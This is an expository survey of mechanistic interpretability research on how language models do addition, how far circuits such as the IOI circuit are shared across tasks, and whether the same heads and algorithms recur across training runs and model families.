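The strongest evidence for a real algorithm comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models that Nikankin and colleagues used, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. But they started from how the models represent numbers instead of from what single neurons do.

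They found that the residual stream at a number token contains a component that grows with the number and several that repeat at regular intervals. They modelled it as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a fitted matrix C. That makes nine quantities per number. Each cosine-sine pair works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, numbers with the same last digit point the same way, while the dial with period 100 shows roughly how large a number below 100 is.

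Adding two numbers then means adding angles. On the period-10 dial, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the period-100 dial, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, and they add up to 342°, the position of 95. In principle the second dial is enough for this sum, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The dials with shorter periods make such errors less likely.

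To check whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activations at that number with a helix fitted to the original number. The table shows the largest rise in the original answer's logit, along with the rises from using the real activations and from a fit that uses the directions in which the activations vary most.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Directions of most variation |
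|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix captures most of the information the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison fit does better on three of the other tasks, probably because the models use something there that the helix leaves out.

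In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. The inputs to the important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those inputs with fitted waves and ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the neurons' real inputs.

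Adding numbers by rotating one dial by the angle of another requires something like the identity cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the model computes it. They know which MLPs turn two helices into one, but not how. They also accept that the trigonometric method could be one of several in an ensemble, and the helix for the sum explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a helical representation than for a trigonometric algorithm.

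### One computation, two descriptions

A neuron that takes its input from a helix can look like a heuristic. Suppose its input follows a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5, and the neuron fires only near the peak. Anyone who plots its activity will label it "the result ends in 5". With period 2, it would look like an odd-or-even rule, and with a long period, it would look like a range. For example, a wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 is above 58% of its peak value from 150 to 180. The same is true from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless the helix component that grows with the number suppresses those peaks.

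Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found could therefore be thresholded waves. They argue that such waves are only part of a wider set of features and rules, and some evidence supports this view. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and waves with those four periods don't describe these features well.

In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structures, turning a smooth curve into a list of separate points. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLPs' outputs with few active features, but not for keeping related inputs close together. The review's example is addition, where the helix seems to turn into lookup-table features.

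*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reproduced the effect with sparse autoencoders, a related tool, on points from a circle. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total activity. Four general features, one for each direction along two axes, can reproduce any point on a circle of radius 1, with activities of |cos θ| and |sin θ| that add up to 1.27 on average. A feature for one specific point needs an activity of only 1, so covering the circle with many narrow features lowers the penalty, even though two coordinates are enough to describe the circle.

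*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found something similar in real language models. Individual features reconstruct small patches of a smooth curve and only together cover the whole of it. One of these curves represents years, so the narrowness of GPT-2's feature for start year 11 may be an artifact of the method used to find it. Lindsey and colleagues also attribute the narrowness of such features to the way transcoders learn.

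Attribution graphs make the collection of heuristics look even more fragmented because each graph covers a single prompt. A graph for 36 + 59 can show how the model handled those two numbers, but not what stays the same across all numbers. Researchers saw the helix only when they compared many numbers at once.

However, shattering can't explain all the evidence for heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues ablated the model's own neurons and used no transcoder, so a transcoder can't have produced their finding that different neurons matter for different sums. It is still uncertain whether those neurons are separate rules or parts of one more orderly computation.

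### A digit-by-digit account

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue for the more orderly reading. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, then swapped those neurons' activations between two sums, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units neurons in the first sum get their activations from the second, the first answer should change from 578 to 573.

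In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed to exactly the predicted mixture in 51% of swaps for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the 70B model were about half as high. Together, the three groups of neurons contained about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of the 8B model, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The swaps show that the model handles the digits fairly independently, but they don't isolate a small mechanism.

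Most of these tests avoided sums with a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues gave the units neurons in 347 + 231 their activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. Column addition would carry the 1 and give 582. The swap mostly favoured 572, so the units neurons change their own digit without passing on a carry, and the model isn't using the method taught in school.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results was in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. This fits both sides of the dispute, since a wave with a short period would also mostly affect the units.

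Work from 2026 strengthens the evidence for waves but not necessarily for the trigonometric algorithm. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a study by Štefánik and colleagues in which models from different families shared wave-like representations of numbers, and the quality of the waves in the output representation predicted arithmetic accuracy. That is hard to explain if the waves are incidental. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on addition don't always develop them. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute remainders, and circular representations appear. If it fits in one token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. The sums in the helix study all have single-token answers, so the task didn't force those models to add by rotation.

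### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct way to check the transcoder is to test the same kind on models whose method is already known. Researchers could build one small model that adds by rotating dials and another that uses a lookup table, then train a transcoder on each. If lookup-table features appear in both, finding them in Claude 3.5 Haiku is no evidence that it uses a lookup table. Researchers could also train transcoders of increasing size on one model. Features that are pieces of a smooth curve should get narrower as the transcoder gets more features, while those that represent real rules should stay about the same width.

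Ablating a transcoder feature can't show whether the model has a separate rule for 6 + 9 or adds by rotating a dial. The feature for "6 plus 9" is inactive on 5 + 9, so removing its output affects only additions of numbers ending in 6 and 9, whichever mechanism the model uses. The experiment has to ablate part of the model itself, such as the neurons that contribute most to 6 + 9, and measure the damage on all 100 pairs of last digits. If the model has a separate rule, most of the damage should be to 6 + 9. If it rotates a dial, the same neurons should serve many pairs, and the damage should spread across them in a regular pattern.

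The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues come close to this test, but many of their rules are too broad to distinguish the two accounts. Ablating all neurons that respond to even numbers, for example, would hurt accuracy on sums with even numbers under either account. GPT-J allows a fairer comparison because both groups studied it. Researchers could replace the same neurons' activations with either fitted waves or simple on-or-off rules, giving each the same number of adjustable parameters. They could then compare the model's accuracy under each replacement on sums not used in the fitting.

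## Whether different tasks use the same components

Mover heads appear in the circuits for many tasks, but a model could still have a separate set for each task. If it reuses one set, then working out one circuit makes the next easier to work out.

### IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues tested this by comparing IOI with Colored Objects. GPT-2 small is poor at Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, after confirming that its IOI circuit is much the same as GPT-2 small's. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a worked example, then lists three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. On IOI it preferred the right name every time.

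"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" used path patching to find GPT-2 Medium's circuits for two tasks, indirect object identification and colored objects, keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads found in total, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, such as "pencil" in a colored objects prompt, and mover heads copy the answer. Many of the mover heads are the same in both tasks, including 15.14 and 16.15.

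The circuits differ in what controls the mover heads' attention. In IOI, three inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to the wrong name, and a negative mover head, 19.1, lowers that name's logit. In Colored Objects, three content gatherer heads attend to the question and direct the movers to the right colour. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours.

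The IOI and Colored Objects circuits overlap by 78%, but two other circuits overlap with them much less. Of the 18 components in GPT-2 medium's greater-than circuit, only three are also in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shares four of its 16 components with both, and all four are mover heads. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. The 78% therefore shows how much two similar tasks can share, but is little evidence about two tasks picked at random.

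### Repairing one circuit with the other

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects but don't help. They attend to all three colours, and to the answer in the worked example, without favouring the wrong colours. Patching them slightly improved the logit difference. Head 19.1 typically gives the colours less than 5% of its attention and most of the rest to the first token, as inactive heads commonly do.

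Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads work as they do in IOI, pointing them at the wrong colours should make the model more accurate. The experiment went as follows:

1. For each prompt, the researchers identified the two wrong colours, such as black and yellow when the question is about the blue pencil.
2. At the last position, they forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to give half of their attention to each wrong colour.
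3. They let the rest of the model run normally, then checked its answer and what the mover heads did.

Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because two circuits can share a head that does different things in each or interacts with different components. Here the researchers used the IOI circuit to correctly predict how heads they hadn't changed would respond in another task. The result for head 19.1 is weaker evidence, because a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will help on almost any task if it is made to attend to the wrong answers. One inhibition head also lowers logits directly,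 but not by enough to explain the improvement.

The researchers must already know the answer to make the intervention, so it can't be used to improve GPT-2's performance on the task. It does show that the later part of the circuit works when it gets the right signal. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't produce this signal itself because the content gatherers, in layers 11 and 12, finish too late for inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

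The overlap shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most directly affect the output on IOI with the ten that do so on Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of XL's top ten IOI heads play the same role on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, even though they aren't in the top ten for that task.

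### Overlap and shared mechanisms can come apart

Most studies measure overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, so 0 means the circuits share nothing and 1 means they are identical. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced EAP-IG, also measured how faithful the circuit for one task was when run on another. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for matching a capital to its country had an overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for putting a word in its category, such as diamonds under gems. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it with other tasks.

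Low overlap can be misleading too. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median overlap between two tasks' connections was only 0.11, and grammar tasks overlapped with one another only slightly more than with tasks such as IOI. But circuits for grammar tasks performed better on other grammar tasks than on non-grammar tasks. A few shared connections may matter a great deal, and the overlap measure gives every connection equal weight.

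### Consistency and specificity

A component can also appear in two circuits because nearly every task depends on it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

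For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP and kept the highest-scoring 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They evaluated the task's circuit with three measures.

Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 60 of them are in the task's circuit, the share for that prompt is 86%. High reuse means the circuit is consistent from prompt to prompt.

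Necessity compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components:

necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit) / normal accuracy

A task's specificity gap is the drop in its accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. If accuracy on addition drops 60 points from ablating its own circuit and an average of 58 points from ablating another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points.

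Li and Subramani ran everything with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which estimates patching effects using modified rules for passing gradients back through the model. They also repeated the search with single MLP neurons as the units. The table gives median reuse and the averages of the other two measures.

| Units | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
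| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are consistent, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they leave out nearly all of what matters on any one prompt.

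These results come from zero ablation. When Li and Subramani repeated the tests but replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeros, the gaps for heads and MLPs were still only 1.6 points with EAP-IG and 6.9 with RelP.

Addition is a partial exception. In another test, the researchers compared tasks in pairs and separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and those found in only one. For every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Even whole heads and MLPs can therefore be task-specific.

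The model may use the same method across prompts even though it reuses few neurons. If a model adds with many narrow heuristics, then 25 + 31 and 62 + 17 should involve mostly different neurons. Li and Subramani found something similar for IOI in Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across IOI prompts, but ablating the features most important to each prompt made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence frame, while the ones that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

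### Why unrelated circuits share so much

Much of the overlap comes from the MLPs. Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% of its components is 24. Any two sets of 24 MLPs out of 26 share at least 22, which makes their overlap at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Ablating such a circuit removes nearly every MLP in the model, so the model would very likely fail at any task.

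This also makes the necessity scores for Gemma hard to interpret. A circuit with 22 of the 26 MLPs leaves only four outside it, which is too few for a matching random set. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use a random set.

But Gemma is only part of the explanation, because the average specificity gap is still between −0.6 and 2.7 points in the Llama and Qwen models, where heads make up between half and three-quarters of the EAP-IG circuits.

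Whole MLPs are also coarse units. Each one in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same MLP but use different neurons in it. The neuron circuits fit this explanation, since they hardly overlapped except between the two sets of science questions.

The search method also matters. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The components in a circuit may therefore depend more on the search method than on the task. Some disagreement is expected because RelP, as Li and Subramani used it, estimates the effect of inserting clean outputs into a corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG also selected more MLPs and more components from early layers than RelP did.

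*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with patching each head individually. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top heads for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28 when ranked by EAP-IG, but only 0.12 when ranked by individual patching. At least part of the overlap EAP-IG finds therefore comes from its approximation.

They also patched each circuit to measure how much this damaged performance on its own task and on the others. On their scale, 0 means no damage and 1 means as much damage as patching every head. Among circuits of up to about 25 heads in three models, those found by individual patching averaged 0.64 on their own task and 0.17 on other tasks, while those found by EAP-IG averaged 0.51 and 0.22.

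So small circuits of heads can be fairly specific. Vaidyanathan and colleagues left out MLPs and replaced outputs with those from a paired prompt rather than with zeros, so their results don't contradict those of Li and Subramani. The results do suggest that lack of specificity is a bigger problem for automated searches that include whole MLPs than for circuits built by hand from heads found by exact patching, such as the IOI circuit.

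### What the shared parts do

The two sets of results are compatible. GPT-2 medium uses the same inhibition and mover heads in two tasks, and larger models have components that are necessary for almost every task. But a component that appears in two circuits is evidence of a shared method only if it is missing from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Otherwise, it might just be a component that most tasks require. Merullo and colleagues have that comparison because they found little overlap with the greater-than circuit, and their intervention shows that some of the shared heads also work together in the same way in both tasks.

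Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B, which are 14 of the model's 28 MLPs and three heads. Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, so it probably does little on these prompts. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

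Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, and much of that goes to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. It could be a general-purpose head that collects relevant information, but the only evidence is attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, which don't show what the head writes. Li and Subramani left the 14 MLPs for future work, so most of the shared core is still unexplained.

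General and specific heads can also occur in the same circuit. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence makes the model more likely to complete the second with "Tokyo". For 19 kinds of relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose ablation most restored the model's preference for the right answer.

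Searches on different relations returned different lists of heads, but many heads appeared repeatedly. On a scale where 1 means that the ablation exactly undoes the harm from the first sentence, heads from a search on all relations together scored 1.46 and heads from a search on the tested relation alone scored 1.40, so both overcorrected. Heads that rarely appeared scored only 0.08. Still, heads from a search on the tested relation worked clearly better than heads from a search on a different one. Zheng and Shi conclude that each list contains both general heads and heads that matter mainly for one relation or a few similar ones.

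*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar mixture for six kinds of instruction, such as requests for a particular format. In all six, heads mostly route information and neurons mostly store and carry out the instruction, but the most important heads and neurons mostly differ from one kind to another. Restoring the neurons found for one kind usually helped that kind most.

### Editing and steering through circuits

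Model editing often changes the weights of a few components, for example to replace an outdated fact. If those components are MLPs that every task uses, the change may affect much more than that fact. Li and Subramani consider this a risk for methods that modify whole weight matrices. They think the risk is smaller for steering methods that add a chosen direction to the model's activations, because two tasks can use the same component but different directions within it.

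Ablating units smaller than whole components can disrupt one task without harming others, but it does not always do so. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ablating groups of sparse features. Removing the groups for facts about countries mostly left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100%, and often left other facts about countries intact. Removing the groups for changing the form of verbs lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62%.

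The Colored Objects intervention suggests that a shared component could be adjusted less disruptively by changing where it attends on certain prompts, without changing its weights. The heads would then work as usual on all other prompts. But a person or another part of the system would have to identify which answers are wrong. The finding that the intervention caused no new mistakes also applies only to Colored Objects prompts.

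Shared components are sometimes the right target, as when a model copies an irrelevant answer from earlier in the prompt. This happens with many kinds of question, so a separate fix for each would be impractical. Zheng and Shi found that ablating the heads from their combined search reduced this copying and harmed performance on ordinary prompts less than ablating a relation-specific set did.

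## Whether the same mechanisms appear in other models

Researchers worked out many of these mechanisms in GPT-2 small, which is the product of one training run. Another model that completes the Mary and John sentence correctly could share three different things with it:

- The same function: something in both models does a certain job, such as noticing that a name has occurred twice.
- The same kind of component: the same type of part does that job, such as an attention head that looks back to the first occurrence.
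- The same algorithm: both models combine the jobs in the same way to reach the answer.

There is good evidence that different models share functions and a few simple kinds of component, such as induction heads. The evidence that they share an algorithm comes almost entirely from one task in one family of models.

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, so there is no reason to expect another model's head 9.6 to do what GPT-2's does. Trott suggests comparing what components do, how deep in the model they are, when they appear in training, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy.

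### When each kind of head appears

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models, each of which has 154 saved checkpoints. They studied IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and the choice between "he" and "she" for a named person. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG at each checkpoint to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only performance because the circuit search required too much compute.

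The main kinds of head appeared at similar points in training whatever the model's size. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads at around the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned IOI. Copy suppression heads appeared in the same period, but at different speeds and with different strengths. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. The 6.9B and 12B models learned IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of the 160M model.

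Trott studied nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes and found the same regularity in heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the runs. The layers they appeared in varied more.

All these models learned from the same text, which may explain the shared schedule. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are most often useful, so models with the same data would learn them in the same order. The results show that size and random seed make little difference to the timing, but a model trained on other text might not develop the same heads at the same point.

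### Heads change while the job continues

Individual heads can stop performing a function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, stopped behaving as one near the end of training, just as head 11.0 started to. Performance stayed roughly the same. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep it stable, but they didn't test this.

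Larger models had larger, more stable circuits. Across the four tasks, the correlation between model size and the number of circuit components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Larger models seem mainly to have more heads doing the same job, rather than more specialised heads.

Retraining a model from scratch also changes its heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each smaller GPT-style design and five of each GPT-2 small design, using a different random seed for each copy. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

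The middle layers were generally the least reproducible. GPT-2 small's induction and inhibition heads are in layers 5 to 8 of 12, so the most interesting steps of the IOI circuit are in the layers most likely to differ after retraining. However, the comparison covers only attention patterns. A retrained model could still perform a head's function even if none of its heads matches the original, because several heads might share that function. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads, which is consistent with this.

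### Measuring "the same algorithm"

If heads come and go, the algorithm could change with them. Tigges and colleagues tested this on IOI by dividing the circuit into three steps and measuring, at each step, how much of the work the expected kinds of head do:

share = effect of the expected heads / effect of all heads that feed into that step

For the last step, this is the share of the heads' direct effect on the logit difference that comes from name movers and copy suppression heads. For the step before, it is the share of the effect on the name movers that comes from the inhibition heads. For the earliest step, it is the share of the effect on the inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate token heads. For example, if all earlier heads together have an effect of 2.0 on the name movers and the inhibition heads account for 1.2 of it, the share is 60%.

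The researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so they stopped counting a head that no longer performed its function and counted its replacement instead. If the model had switched to a different method, heads outside the expected types would have contributed more, and the shares would have dropped. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

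This is a sensible test, and better evidence than a list of similar-looking heads. But a share just above 50% leaves room for a second mechanism that contributes nearly as much. The thresholds for counting a head were also low. A head could count as a name mover if it passed the copying test on more than 10% of samples, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small pass on over 95%. For induction and duplicate token heads, an above-average score was enough, although the researchers also inspected these heads by hand. The shares also leave out the MLPs, whose role in IOI remains largely unexplained.

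Two models can also use the same kind of head differently. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression lowers the score of the right name on IOI. In the Pythia models it helps, because earlier components already predict both names and the heads mostly suppress the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. Pythia-160M also doesn't use duplicate token heads, though the larger models do. So the Pythia models seem to share the broad steps of the algorithm with one another and with GPT-2, but not all its details.

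### Three models from different families

Xu studied models from more than one family, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, where the prompt states which city each of two people lives in and the model must name one person's city.

For each task, Xu screened the heads by where they attend, using both general patterns, such as attention to the previous token, and task-specific ones, such as attention from the end of the prompt to the start year in greater-than. Xu then ablated the selected heads and compared the damage with that from ablating ten random sets of the same number of heads in the same layers. The table gives the group Xu identified as most important in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

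| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous token, −82 | Inhibition-like, −32 | Mover-like, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 | Previous token, −6 |
| Sequences | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific, −16 | Previous token, −32 | Previous token, −38 |

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all have heads with the attention patterns expected from GPT-2, but they don't always depend on these heads. On IOI, ablating the mover-like heads in Pythia or the previous token heads in OLMo slightly raised accuracy. In OLMoE, ablating the inhibition-like heads left accuracy about the same.

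The screens also selected some heads that interfered with the task. Ablating the five heads first selected for variable binding in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the task. The −16 in the table is for the heads Xu selected after excluding heads of this type. In OLMo, the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered, so Xu recommends ablating each selected head separately.

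Xu concludes that the method carries over to new models but the circuits don't, so researchers should work out each model's circuit from scratch. This is sound practical advice, but the results are weak evidence that the models use different algorithms, for several reasons.

The group of heads whose ablation does the most damage is the hardest to replace, but it doesn't necessarily define the algorithm. Suppose two models both pass information from previous token heads to induction heads, then to inhibition heads and mover heads. If one model has backups for its mover heads and the other has backups for its previous token heads, the most damaging group to ablate will differ even though the algorithm is the same. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit also includes previous token heads, so Pythia's dependence on them doesn't necessarily mean that it uses a different algorithm.

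The choice of measure matters too. Xu counts an answer as correct only if the right name outscores every other token. OLMoE ranks the right name first on 58.6% of IOI prompts, but ranks it above the wrong name on 99.6%. Ablating its inhibition-like heads cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Inhibition-like heads therefore matter for IOI in all three models by at least one of these measures.

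Xu also did not check whether the screens recover a known circuit. GPT-2 small was the obvious model for this check, but Xu set it aside after measuring an unusually low IOI score for it. Xu says that no two of the twelve cases share the same most important group and a similar effect size, but the two OLMo models look much alike on variable binding.

### The mixture-of-experts hypothesis

Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. Xu notes that OLMoE depends most on previous token heads in three of the four tasks, and proposes that mixture-of-experts models of about this size generally build other skills on top of these heads. The experts may need a reliable way to get information from earlier positions, which previous token heads could provide. IOI would be an exception because it mainly involves copying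 a name at the last position.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, and on the greater-than task the previous token heads mattered only slightly more than the task-specific ones (6.0 points against 4.6). On IOI, ablating the previous token heads in OLMoE raised accuracy by 26 points. OLMo, which has no experts, also depends most on previous token heads for variable binding. Xu presents the idea as a starting hypothesis and proposes testing whether the pattern also appears in other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX, and in one trained on Pythia's data.

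### Other differences between families

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5 depend on very different numbers of heads. On IOI, ablating a single head removed over 80% of the logit difference in all three Qwen models, whereas the three Pythia models needed two to five ablations. On continuing repeated random sequences, the Qwen models needed two to six ablations, and the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

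The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive IOI head is in layer 0, where ablation can also damage the processing of words in general. In OLMo, ablating five random heads from layer 0 lowered performance on Xu's sequence task by an average of 57.5 points. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, so it doesn't rule out this kind of general damage.

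In Gemma-3-4B, name movers are hard to find. *Test, then Route* (2026) ranked the heads that carry the choice between the two names to the last position. The strongest accounted for only 27% of the effect, and three of the top ten had a copying score of zero. The choice evidently still reaches the last position, but many heads carry it, and some of them don't copy names. Depth also differs between model families. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model handles the structure of computer code in its early layers and a Qwen model in its late ones.

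None of these studies measured the three shares that Tigges and colleagues used. Measuring them in OLMo, Qwen and Gemma would be the most direct way to find out whether the IOI algorithm exists outside GPT-2 and Pythia.

### An agreement circuit that shrinks

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement down to single neurons in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. In this task, a model should predict "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

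The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got both sentences of a pair right 99.0% of the time, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. After that, the circuit changed far more than accuracy, which fell by a few percentage points.

To measure the circuit's size, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject and counted how many it took to pass two tests. Replacing the neurons' outputs with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with outputs from the partner sentence had to move the preference at least halfway towards the other verb. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31. In eight of the smaller models, it fell from 345–766 neurons to 6–58. The other two had setbacks during training, after which the count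 jumped and the circuit consisted of almost entirely different neurons.

The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed too. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 did most of this early in training, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important, and the neurons gradually switched to it. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models, and in all ten the final leading head was in the last third of the layers. So the same kind of component performs the same function across training runs, but the individual heads differ.

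Yao and colleagues worked out a detailed circuit only for the fully trained Pythia-1B. It has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, head 13.7 carries the signal to the last position, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Only three of those eight support the correct verb form, while the other five oppose it. Ablating those five strengthens the model's preference for the correct form by about a quarter.

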